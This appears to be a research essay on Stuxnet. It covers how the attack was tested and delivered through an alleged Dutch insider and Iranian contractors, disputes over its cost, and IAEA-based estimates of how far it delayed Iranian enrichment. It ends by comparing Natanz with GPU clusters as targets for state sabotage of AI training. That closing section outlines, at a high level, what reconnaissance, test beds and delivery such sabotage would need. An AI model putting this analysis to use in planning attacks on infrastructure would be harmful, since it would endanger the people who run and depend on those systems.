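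Both accounts fit the rotor-speed attack better than the valve attack. Sanger described centrifuges that sped up or slowed down until they broke, and the reported tests at Dimona began about a year after Stuxnet 0.5 was in circulation. Nobody has publicly described a trial of the valve attack, which worked entirely through the gas and so needed a working cascade. Zetter told Congress that the attackers built a "makeshift cascade" from the same materials and to the same design as Iran's, but she gave no place or date. The attackers probably tested the valve attack, since it was the more complicated of the two, but this is an inference from the code.

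The 2011 article also mentioned the Idaho National Laboratory, which in 2008 had studied weaknesses in Siemens controllers with the company's cooperation. RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011) concluded that this research could have helped the developers understand some characteristics of the target, but that it did not explain how they had fitted the code to Iran's plant. The research also came too late for version 0.5. In RANE's view, the tests at Dimona would have confirmed that the program worked and would damage only its intended target.

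### What a trial can show

Specialists who have only Stuxnet's code still disagree about what it did to the rotors, because the effect of its commands depends on the weight of the rotor, the friction in its bearings, flaws in the metal and the behaviour of the gas. Somebody with a working centrifuge can send the commands and measure what happens.

A trial can also show what the operators would notice. Before it fails, a rotor may make an unusual noise or vibrate enough to set off the safety valves. An attacker who wants the failures to look natural has to know about these signs in advance.

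A few centrifuges are enough to show officials that the code can destroy one, but testing subtler sabotage takes many more machines and more time. Suppose the attackers wanted to raise the normal failure rate from 10 percent a year to 20 percent. In a trial of ten centrifuges, they would expect two failures a year instead of one, but ten unsabotaged machines would have two or more failures about one year in four anyway. In a full cascade of 164, they would expect about 33 failures instead of 16, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

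Even a full cascade would not have matched Natanz exactly. Libya's machines came from Khan's suppliers, while Iran made many of its own parts and often ran its centrifuges below their official speed. A trial also could not show how Iran's engineers would respond to the failures. If they changed the operating speed or replaced the controllers, the attackers would need an insider or software already in the plant to find out.

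### The Dutch insider

Zetter and Modderkolk reported in 2019 that the engineer recruited by the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had both gathered information and brought Stuxnet into Natanz on a USB flash drive. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* notes that their report relied on four intelligence sources, one of whom called the insider "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz".

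In January 2024, Modderkolk published a different version in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, after a two-year investigation and interviews with dozens of people. He identified the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports that the AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005, after the American and Israeli services asked for help. Van Sabben worked for a heavy-transport company in Dubai, and his business in Iran and his Iranian wife gave him ordinary reasons to travel there.

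Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* points out that the 2019 report described the insider as Iranian. This casts some doubt on the rest of the earlier story, including the mechanic's job and the repeated visits to study the plant's systems. Modderkolk's first sources may have been mistaken about the insider's nationality or may have disguised it. There may also have been two insiders.

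One of *de Volkskrant*'s sources said that the malware arrived on a water pump that van Sabben installed. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". That is a good objection to the pump story as told, but it doesn't rule out that van Sabben brought in other equipment. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, would not tell the newspaper whether the pump story was true, because the matter was still classified.

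Reports also disagree about when van Sabben died. SecurityWeek says two weeks after the attack, while Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, says two years after. In *The malware that cost a billion dollars to develop?*, the security writer Graham Cluley says van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009, shortly after leaving Iran. If van Sabben delivered the code in 2007, two years is about right, and SecurityWeek's two weeks are probably counted from his last trip. A 2007 delivery would also mean that the code was version 0.5, as Costin Raiu, a former research director at Kaspersky, suggested in Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes*.

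It is also unclear how much van Sabben or the AIVD knew. His family told the newspaper that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, but he may not have known what he was carrying. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse says the AIVD's active participation "cannot be stated with certainty".

The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. After the 2019 report, a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the duty to protect sources ruled out any comment on an alleged Dutch role. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024), the government acknowledged only that it had read the new article. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024) records another member's request for a full timeline of van Sabben's mission, including when the CIA and Mossad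 approached the AIVD.

The claim that an insider helped is more credible than any particular detail. In both accounts, an AIVD recruit brought the code in, and Zetter repeated in 2025 that the attackers had needed an insider. But she and Modderkolk wrote the 2019 report together, so the sources are not fully independent.

### The contractors

The later versions probably reached Natanz through people who did not know they were helping. Symantec traced their spread to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, two of them more than once. In 2014 Kaspersky named the five as Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda Industrial Group, Control Gostar Jahed and Kala Electric. Several of them worked in industrial automation, so their staff might carry a computer into an enrichment plant.

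In the shortest case, the attackers compiled the code 12 hours before the first infection. That leaves little time for an agent to take a flash drive to Iran, so the attackers probably had another way into at least one of the companies.

In an article that Schneier quotes, Langner called such contractors good at narrow engineering tasks "but lousy at cybersecurity". He added that specialists had worried for years about disloyal employees but had not considered insiders who would unknowingly help deploy a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security had suggested in December 2010 that Natanz's own staff might have carried Stuxnet in after using infected personal computers. No public record shows which company or employee took the later versions into the plant.

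Van Sabben died five months before the first of these infections. If he had been the attackers' way into Natanz, his death might explain why the 2009 version had to spread by itself. But he may have finished his part long before he died, and the attackers may have stopped relying on him for other reasons.

An attacker might not need an insider to reach a less isolated target. Zetter told Congress that in 2013 a researcher found 30,000 internet-connected systems that anybody could control without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York.

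### The billion-dollar figure

The 2024 *Volkskrant* article also reported a new cost estimate, from a source who recalled Hayden saying that Stuxnet had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. The figure is a second-hand recollection, with no account of what it covered.

Cluley found the billion-dollar estimate hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it. SecurityWeek reports that Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, of the security company WithSecure, also had doubts. According to a reader's comment under Cluley's article, Raiu put the cost of creating the malware at $20 million in 2005 dollars and that of the whole operation at $1 billion. If the comment is accurate, Raiu mainly disputed what the billion dollars had paid for, rather than the total.

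Hayden may also have had a larger programme in mind. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* describes Nitro Zeus, an American plan to bring Iran to a halt by cyberattack if war broke out. Sources in the documentary *Zero Days* said Nitro Zeus had cost "hundreds of millions, maybe billions", and that Stuxnet was only a small part of it. The two operations could have shared staff, software and access to Iranian networks, so even an official who had seen the accounts might have struggled to separate out Stuxnet's cost.

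The $300 million that Lindsay cited may also have paid for other projects. Stuxnet could plausibly have cost several hundred million dollars in total, or possibly a billion including all the spying and preparation, but neither figure is credible for the code alone.

### Who spent more, attacker or defender?

Two comparisons of the attackers' costs with Iran's reached opposite conclusions. *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calculated that Iran spent about seven times as much as the attackers. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) summarised a study which found that the attackers probably spent roughly ten times as much as Iran.

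| | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' cost | $4.7 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Defender's cost | $34.3 million | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Largest cost to the attackers | Salaries of a ten-person team | Intelligence |

The two nearly agree about the defender, so almost the whole dispute is about the attackers.

Malone assumed a team of ten people working for four years on an average US government salary of $87,644, which comes to about $3.5 million. Malone included another $242,000 for computers and $20,000 for a single centrifuge, then added 25 percent for secrecy, a figure from a memoir about secret aircraft projects at Lockheed.

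Symantec had estimated that five to ten people wrote the code in six months, which is at most five person-years of work, and Malone allowed for forty. But his calculation includes only one centrifuge, not a cascade, and nothing for recruiting an insider or collecting intelligence inside Iran. Pricing in 164 centrifuges instead of one would raise the total only to about $8.8 million, so what he left out was mainly the work of specialists and spies.

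Malone's figure for the defender is also rough. Malone averages three very different estimates of Iran's nuclear budget, ranging from $224 million to $826 million, to get about $440 million, then assumes that Iran spent 7.8 percent of this on security because the US nuclear weapons agency did. That share includes physical protection such as guards and fences, which Iran would have needed even without Stuxnet.

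*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief by Slayton (2017), explains why intelligence was so expensive. Engineers often pass on the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant by word of mouth and never write it down, so a hacker cannot steal it from a computer and a state needs spies on the ground. The attackers also had to pay programmers and nuclear engineers who understood enrichment. Failed attempts add to the cost, and successful intruders rarely reveal how many times they failed.

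Slayton's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates made years afterwards, and Slayton says one purpose of making them was to show how uncertain such estimates are. Valeriano, a political scientist who reviewed the study, urged other scholars to estimate both sides' costs in the same way but thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that an influential case deserves study even if it is atypical.

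Slayton's estimate of what the attackers spent is the better one because it includes the work that made Stuxnet different from ordinary malware. It also supports Lindsay's argument that breaking in is much easier than turning the break-in into a weapon.

#### Cost against value

Slayton argues that costs mean little without benefits, and that we should compare the attacker's benefit minus its cost with the defender's benefit minus its cost. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on Stuxnet or on defending against it. Their leaders were therefore unlikely to worry much about the price.

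This makes the operation look better for the attackers than the cost comparison alone does. Slayton puts the delay to Iran's programme at less than three months. If stopping the programme for a year was worth $10 billion to the attackers, that delay was worth up to $2.5 billion, which is more than most estimates of the operation's cost. The calculation is generous because it assumes that the value of a delay is proportional to its length. It also leaves out Slayton's point that Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber weapons.

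So a state could have spent ten times as much as its victim and still have thought it worthwhile. Slayton warns that the expense of attacking industrial systems is no reason to be complacent about defending them.

### The limits of organisation

If money did not limit the attackers, the supply of skilled people and the difficulty of coordinating them may have. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reached a similar conclusion about a much larger attack in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which asks what it would take for hackers using AI to cause $100 billion of damage through the grid.

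The study estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days without power, some 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The researchers considered two ways of causing it: physically damaging important equipment, or setting off a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. They found no single technical problem that would prevent either. The main constraint was the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

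Stuxnet had one main target, so its makers did not face the same problem of scale. But they too needed a combination of skills rarely found in one organisation. Programmers, centrifuge engineers and people who could recruit agents had to work on the same secret project for years, in at least two countries. If Raiu's reported figures are right, creating the malware made up about 2 percent of the total cost, so an AI system that wrote all of it for free would have saved very little.

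AI could reduce other costs, for example by helping analysts understand stolen documents. GovAI also thinks that attacks causing $10 billion of damage would be considerably easier. But it doubts that better tools would much change the risk of the $100 billion attack from the most capable states. Those states may already be able to carry one out, and fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside open conflict.

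## How long Stuxnet delayed Iranian enrichment

Published estimates of the delay range from nothing to more than five years. Attempts to measure it mostly use the same evidence, the IAEA's roughly quarterly reports on Iran. IAEA inspectors count the centrifuges and measure the low-enriched uranium (LEU), but seldom explain why a centrifuge has stopped.

### What the inspectors recorded

The table combines figures from the IAEA's February 2010 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, with figures from other reports in the series and from analysts who compiled them. The last column is from *Earliest Date Possible for Iran's First Bomb* (Jones, 2012), which averaged output over the reporting period that ended nearest each date.

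| Date | Centrifuges in place | In cascades that were enriching | LEU output per month (kg of uranium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Still rising | About 5,000 | 53 |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | Under 4,000 | 57 |
| January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 78 |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 80 |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 95 |
| February 2011 | About 8,000 | 5,184 | 88 |
| November 2011 | About 8,000 | 6,208 | 97 |

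The Cato Institute describes the same increase as Jones when it writes that output rose from 80 to 120 kg a month. Its figures are higher because they give the weight of uranium hexafluoride, which inspectors measure and which is about 68 percent uranium, while Jones counted only the uranium.

The number of centrifuges in place is a poor guide to damage. By the IAEA's count, it fell by only 82 between November 2009 and January 2010, to 8,610, although by then Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, which held 1,804 machines. *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010) gives a figure of 6,724, which equals exactly 41 full cascades, so it apparently leaves out the disconnected ones. By that count, the plant had lost more than a fifth of its machines.

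The number of centrifuges enriching uranium is a more useful measure, but inspectors record it on a single day and count whole cascades. In its November 2010 report, the IAEA warned that some of the 4,816 centrifuges it counted as enriching might not be receiving gas. Iran could also leave a working cascade idle, so a fall in the number can result from damage, caution or a change of plan.

Output is the best measure of what Iran gained from the plant. Inspectors verify the total once a year and rely largely on Iran's own estimates in between. Those estimates matter for the winter of 2009–10, when output apparently jumped by 37 percent while centrifuges were breaking. Iran estimated that it had made 257 kg of LEU hexafluoride between 23 November and 29 January, but instruments measured only 159 kg going into the product cylinders. The rest was presumably among the material that the IAEA said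 was still in the plant's cold traps.

The next inventory leaves little doubt that the increase was real, whatever happened in any one month. Between 22 November 2009 and 17 October 2010, the verified total rose by 1,327 kg of hexafluoride, or about 83 kg of uranium a month, compared with an average of about 55 kg a month in Jones's figures for the previous year.

A short stoppage can still be missed in these averages. No cascade was enriching on 16 November 2010, but Iran told inspectors that 28 were running again by 22 November. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) wondered in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran gave no reason for the halt, but it may have been repairing damage or clearing the malware from its computers. At that autumn's rate, a six-day halt would have reduced output by about 20 kg of uranium.

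### The thousand lost centrifuges

The losses were concentrated in A26, the second of the three modules in the hall. According to Albright and colleagues, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching in June 2009 and ten in August. In November six were enriching and the other 12 were spinning without gas. Some time in the next three months, a major problem affected at least 11 of the module's cascades.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran removed and replaced 1,000 centrifuges. Inspectors saw the removals but did not examine the rotors, so the institute's conclusion that the machines had broken is an inference. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a Washington Post article, adds that hundreds of new machines soon arrived to replace them.

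At the normal failure rate of about 10 percent a year, Iran should have expected to lose about 220 of its 8,700 centrifuges in three months. Normal failures therefore don't account for nearly 800 of the roughly 1,000 it lost. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* cites the institute's estimate that about 2,000 centrifuges had broken since the plant opened in 2007. Even if Stuxnet destroyed all 1,000, ordinary faults had destroyed about as many.

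Albright and colleagues considered other causes of the A26 failures. Iran might have built the centrifuges badly, but that would not explain why they lasted so long before failing. Or A26 might have been the first module with Iranian-made parts, if A. Q. Khan's network had secretly supplied the centrifuges in A24. That would require up to 2,500 more Pakistani machines than Iran or Pakistan has admitted to, and there is no evidence of such a shipment.

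Judging by the timing, Stuxnet probably caused most of the unusual centrifuge losses. The attackers released the version that changed rotor speeds in June 2009, and the number of A26 cascades enriching uranium had begun to fall by August. Nobody has published an examination of a broken rotor that would prove Stuxnet was the cause.

Writers also differ on what share of the plant's centrifuges were damaged. The Cato Institute puts the number at about 980, "one-fifth" of the total, while Albright and colleagues describe 1,000 as just over a tenth. One-fifth is roughly right if the total includes only the centrifuges that were enriching in spring 2009, and just over a tenth is roughly right if it includes all those in place that November.

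### Did rising output mean there was no delay?

Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of Stuxnet's impact was "circumstantial and inconclusive". She relied on the inspectors' yearly inventories, which she considered the most credible information available. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasoned that there was no setback because the plant's performance improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. She conceded that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate".

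Jones (2011) had already made a similar case in *What Cyber Attack?*, pointing out that by early 2011 Iran was making low-enriched uranium 60 percent faster than in 2009, the year of the alleged attacks. But this comparison is weak, because if sabotage held output down in 2009, a recovery would also produce a large increase.

A better test is how much work each centrifuge did. The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment effort, and takes account of both the amount of uranium processed and how far the plant separates it. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculated the average output of the centrifuges that were enriching:

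| Period | SWU per centrifuge per year |
|---|---|
| May to November 2008 | About 0.7 to 0.8 |
| November 2008 to October 2009 | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| November 2009 to August 2010 | About 0.9 |
| May to August 2011 | 0.74 |

Albright and Walrond suggest that output per centrifuge rose after the losses because the remaining machines, mostly in the older A24 module, had always performed better. This can explain a higher average, but the plant's total output also rose by more than a third. Shutting down a bad cascade can't raise the total, because it removes whatever that cascade was producing. The remaining centrifuges must have started to work better, so something had been limiting their output in 2009.

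Sabotage may have caused the low output per centrifuge, or it may have been the ordinary trouble of starting up a new module. The rotor-speed attack cannot explain all of it, because output was already low in the winter of 2008–09, months before the developers compiled the version of Stuxnet that carried that attack. The earlier valve attack, which the Institute for Science and International Security thinks was active by late 2007, could have been responsible. If so, Natanz has no production record from before the sabotage that would make a fair comparison.

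The inspectors' figures allow a rough upper limit on the delay. Iran produced 55 kg of uranium a month in the year to November 2009 and 83 kg a month in the following 11 months. If it would have produced 83 kg a month in the first period without Stuxnet, it lost about 340 kg, or four months' output at the later rate. Assuming instead that 5,000 centrifuges would have run throughout that year at the later output per machine raises the loss to more than 600 kg, or seven to eight months' output. That estimate is on the high side, because the plant had that many centrifuges enriching only briefly and some of its problems surely had ordinary causes.

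Barzashka is right that the public record shows no fall in yearly output, but that record is also consistent with a loss of several months' production. This makes her concession about faster growth important.

#### A net benefit to Iran?

Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran", as quoted in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*. In her view, the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, so later cyberattacks on them would be harder. She also argued that Iran could make progress quietly because the world thought its programme had suffered a major setback.

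The point about security is plausible, since Iran learned of a weakness it might otherwise have missed. The claim about quiet progress is less convincing. The IAEA published Iran's output every few months, so foreign governments that believed in a long delay could check. The UN Security Council also adopted another resolution against the nuclear programme in June 2010. Iran would have benefited overall only if these gains outweighed the lost centrifuges and whatever LEU they would have made, and nobody has measured the gains.

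### Estimates in months and years

The longest estimates of the delay came early. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Kaspersky's view that Stuxnet may have set Iran back five years or more. The Cato Institute says early claims of three to five years were later replaced by estimates of months.

In 2012 Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally estimated that Stuxnet had set back Iranian enrichment by 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. The administration never published its calculation, and its officials had a stake in the estimate because they had run the operation.

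In January 2011, Broad, Markoff and Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that Meir Dagan, the departing head of Mossad, had told Israeli legislators that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015. His forecast covered the whole nuclear programme, not just enrichment, and Israel was also hindering the programme by other means. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, spoke of a similar delay but credited sanctions. Neither statement isolates the effect of Stuxnet.

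Langner also estimated a delay of two years, but did not show how he reached the figure. He agrees that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce LEU production, so he must have meant another kind of delay. He also claims that Iran had 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010. These seem to have been centrifuges that were already installed but not enriching, since the IAEA counted 8,856 in place and 3,772 enriching, a difference of 5,084. Nobody outside Iran knew how many of them worked.

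One series of the inspectors' figures does show a delay of about two years. About 5,000 centrifuges were enriching in spring 2009, and Iran did not regain that number until the winter of 2010–11, about 20 months later. Iran took even longer to use the whole plant. acamedia.info's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* reports that 8,808 centrifuges were operating in February 2012, about as many as Iran had in place in November 2009. Officials may have been thinking of this lost expansion, but that is a guess.

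The institute's February 2011 update fits the evidence best. According to Dawn, the update concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup of LEU". The last claim is slightly too strong, because a stockpile can keep growing and still be smaller than it would have been. Distinguishing the number of centrifuges at work from the amount of uranium produced resolves much of the dispute, so an official's "two years" and a sceptic's "a few months" can describe the same events. Slayton's estimate of under three months and Lindsay's view that enrichment slowed only temporarily are both compatible with a much longer delay in expansion.

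### What Iran would have done otherwise

Every estimate of the delay depends on a guess about how Natanz would have run without Stuxnet, and the hardest part of that guess is explaining why centrifuges were idle. In August 2010, none of the 18 cascades installed in module A28 was enriching, nor were 12 of the 18 in A26 (IAEA, 2010).

Iran may have left intact centrifuges idle because it feared breaking more of them. Dawn reported that the institute thought Iran had shut down many centrifuges and taken other steps that probably limited further damage. If fear of damage kept the intact machines idle, their lost production counts as an effect of Stuxnet.

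Iran may also have been unable to run its centrifuges well. Oelrich told the *Financial Times* in 2010 that they were working at only 20 percent efficiency. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?*, replied that the latest data showed two to three times that, and perhaps more. Even at the higher figure, the IR-1 was producing less than it should have, and Iran would have had that trouble without any malware.

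Or Iran may not have wanted to run more. Langner thinks it was following a long-term strategy and was in no hurry to build up LEU. The Cato Institute cites nearly the opposite view from Trita Parsi, then president of the National Iranian American Council, who had interviewed Iranian officials. Parsi says Iran deliberately expanded the programme to show that pressure would fail. If so, some of the growth after 2009 was a reaction to pressure, possibly including the sabotage, so it is poor evidence that the sabotage did no harm.

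A shortage of natural uranium was not the cause. Iran had converted 371 tonnes into uranium hexafluoride by August 2009, and Natanz had used only about 35 tonnes of the gas by October 2010.

The supply of parts is a more likely constraint. Albright and Walrond reported in 2011 that sanctions had left Iran short of maraging steel, a very strong steel used in the flexible sections of the IR-1's rotor. If Iran could build only a limited number of centrifuges, each one that broke brought it closer to that limit. Iran had enough spares to restore the count to 8,856 by August 2010, but the count then fell to about 8,000 and stayed there. This would fit a shortage that Stuxnet had contributed to, although ordinary breakage also used up parts.

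The plant's performance also worsened in 2011, when Iran needed about 5,860 centrifuges to make what 4,820 had made the year before. Albright and Walrond mention newer cascades that worked badly and machines nearly five years old. They add that Stuxnet's speed changes may have shortened the lives of rotors that survived the attack. Some of the damage may therefore have appeared after most people had stopped looking for it, but the IAEA's figures don't distinguish it from wear.

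Iran also changed its enrichment policy in February 2010, when it began enriching some of its low-enriched uranium to nearly 20 percent at the smaller pilot plant in Natanz and moved about 1,950 kg of uranium hexafluoride there as feed. A country can move closer to weapons material even while it falls behind in the number of centrifuges it runs.

### What a thousand idle centrifuges cost

A simple calculation shows how much uranium was at stake. Suppose that 1,000 centrifuges, each capable of 0.8 SWU a year, stood idle for six months:

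1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 400 SWU

Converting this into LEU depends on how much work each kilogram takes. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. The assumed concentrations are 3.5 percent in the product and 0.4 percent in the depleted waste, called tails. Since no uranium-235 disappears, each kilogram of product needs (3.5 − 0.4) ÷ (0.711 − 0.4), or about 9.97 kg of natural uranium, and leaves 8.97 kg of tails.

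Engineers give uranium at each concentration x a "value" according to the formula V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). The value is about 3.085 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that goes in:

3.085 + (8.97 × 5.473) − (9.97 × 4.869) ≈ 3.6 SWU per kg

Dividing 400 by 3.6 gives roughly 110 kg of uranium. Iran made that much in about six weeks in 2010.

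The estimated loss depends on how well the centrifuges would have worked. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated only 0.64 SWU per centrifuge in the winter of 2011–12, which would reduce the loss to about 90 kg. At the early 2010 figure of 0.9 SWU, the loss would be about 125 kg.

The estimated delay depends even more on which centrifuges are counted. The 12 idle cascades in A26 had 1,968 machines. If all of them could otherwise have run for a year at 0.8 SWU each, Iran lost about 430 kg of LEU, or five months' output. But in November 2009, before most of the breakage, those cascades were already spinning without gas. If Iran would have left them that way, destroying them did not reduce its LEU production.

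#### How close this came to a bomb

According to Jones, Iran had stockpiled about 2,200 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent by February 2011. A loss of 110 kg is about 5 percent of that.

Jones assumed that a weapon needs 20 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran could have made it by enriching LEU further in the Natanz cascades, first to 19.7 percent and then to 90 percent. His figures imply that this would take about 1,800 kg of LEU, including what Iran had already used to make its 20 percent material. A secret plant designed for the purpose could do it with about 600 kg, because it would waste less. The 110 kg is between 6 and 18 percent of the LEU needed for one bomb.

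Iran's total production of low-enriched uranium (LEU) passed 1,800 kg around the beginning of July 2010. With another 110 kg, it would have reached that total about six weeks earlier. Once past 1,800 kg, Iran had enough LEU for one weapon by either method, and a somewhat smaller stockpile would not have prevented it from making one.

### Four kinds of delay

Iran probably lost between zero and a few months' enrichment output to Stuxnet. The loss could have reached eight months' output only if Stuxnet caused nearly everything that went wrong with enrichment in 2009.

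The delay in capacity, meaning the number of centrifuges Iran had running, was longer. That number took about 20 months to recover, though breakage and Iran's own decisions account for an unknown part of that time. Jones (2012), in *Iran's Rapid Enrichment Progress*, calculated that by May 2012 Iran's total enrichment capacity was three times what it had been in 2009. Part of that capacity came from Fordow, a better-protected plant near Qom that Iran had started building before Stuxnet was discovered.

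The delay caused by lost confidence is harder to date. Unexplained failures may have made managers reluctant to start more cascades, and the idle centrifuges of 2010 are consistent with that. But the inspectors' reports don't show whether centrifuges were idle because managers were reluctant to run them or because equipment was broken. Some of the lost capacity may have been due to this reluctance, so adding the two delays together could count the same months twice.

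The effect on the time to a weapon was smaller. Jones estimated in 2011 that with 5,184 centrifuges Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 65 days. Without 1,000 of them, it would have taken about two weeks longer. That is useful warning time, but far less than two years. The estimate also covers only the uranium. Iran would still have needed a working weapon design and a decision to build one, and Stuxnet targeted neither. The Critical Threats Project (2012) modelled a similar dash for weapons material, but said Iran did not appear to be attempting one.

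Dagan's forecast of 2015 was about this last kind of delay. Iran had no bomb by then, but that is weak evidence of how well Stuxnet worked, because Iran may have chosen not to build one.

### Later attacks on Natanz

On 11 April 2021 an explosion destroyed the power supply to the centrifuges at Natanz and damaged thousands of them. Early reports called it a cyberattack, but Iranian and Western accounts later agreed that a planted bomb caused it. Observers widely attribute the attack to Israel.

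Iran recovered from this explosion faster than it had regained its enrichment capacity after Stuxnet. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) found that by mid-November, 28 cascades of IR-1 centrifuges were enriching again, along with eight cascades of more advanced models. It put Iran's capacity at about 12,400 SWU a year, and an analysis in The Cipher Brief (2022) put it at about 16,600 by the following September. The 3,772 centrifuges enriching in January 2010 had a capacity of about 3,400. Iran had also responded to the explosion by raising its enrichment level from 20 to 60 percent, which brought it closer to weapons-grade material than before the attack.

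Iran restricted inspectors' access to Natanz after the explosion, and an agreement that had kept some surveillance cameras in use later collapsed. Outsiders therefore have a less complete record of the plant's recovery from the explosion than of its recovery from Stuxnet.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran, and American aircraft struck Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear site at Isfahan. Bombs can destroy buildings, power supplies and many kinds of machine at once, and they work even if the target's engineers notice the attack. A February 2026 commentary from RUSI, the British defence institute that published Barzashka's article, warned that cyber operations might take years to prepare and that some systems would remain out of reach. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, so they evidently did not think the first bombing had been enough.

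## How GPU clusters differ from Natanz as a target

To sabotage Natanz quietly, the attackers needed detailed reconnaissance, a test bed, target-specific code and somebody to carry the code into the plant. A state that wanted to spoil a rival's AI training in the same way would need some version of all four. It would be easier to start with a GPU cluster, because much of the equipment is on sale and its makers publish manuals, but the attack could be harder to finish because a cluster is too big to copy and changes much faster than Natanz did.

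| Requirement | At Natanz | For a GPU cluster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Secret layout, much the same for years | Public manuals for the chips and common software, but private training code that changes within weeks | Easier to begin, harder to keep up to date |
| Test bed | Replica centrifuges and probably a working cascade | Chips that anyone can rent, but no copy of the whole cluster | Easier for the parts, harder for the whole |
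| Target-specific code | Fitted to rare equipment | Could run on equipment found in many places | Easier to write, harder to confine to one target |
| Delivery | Somebody carries the code across an air gap | Usually a network connection | Easier, unless the cluster is isolated |

Langner's point that standard equipment makes a target cheaper to attack applies to AI only as far as the clusters are alike.

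### How alike the clusters are

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put the company's share at about three-fifths in November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts it at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.

The mix of chips varies a lot between companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google's own chips, TPUs, account for almost 4 million of that. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have relied mostly on Nvidia. Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, but Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. OpenAI predominantly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip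 Users Documentation*. Someone who had studied Nvidia's hardware would therefore know a lot about the machines that train OpenAI's models but much less about most of Google's.

China's market has become more varied within a year. The table uses figures from the market research firm IDC. Those for 2025 come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and those for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

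| Maker | Share of AI chips shipped in China, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | About 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 3% | 4% |

On these figures, the chance that two randomly chosen chips came from the same maker fell from about 35 percent to about 20 percent. TechNode attributes the shift to US export restrictions, which limited Nvidia's supplies while Chinese companies shipped more. The restrictions are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but they also push Chinese companies towards hardware that American intelligence agencies will find harder to study.

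Nvidia's position is stronger in training the most advanced models, which is what a saboteur would care about. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still led there even though Chinese makers had passed half of their home market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's production this year is mixed, with two versions of its newest model, a large batch of an older one, and memory from several sources.

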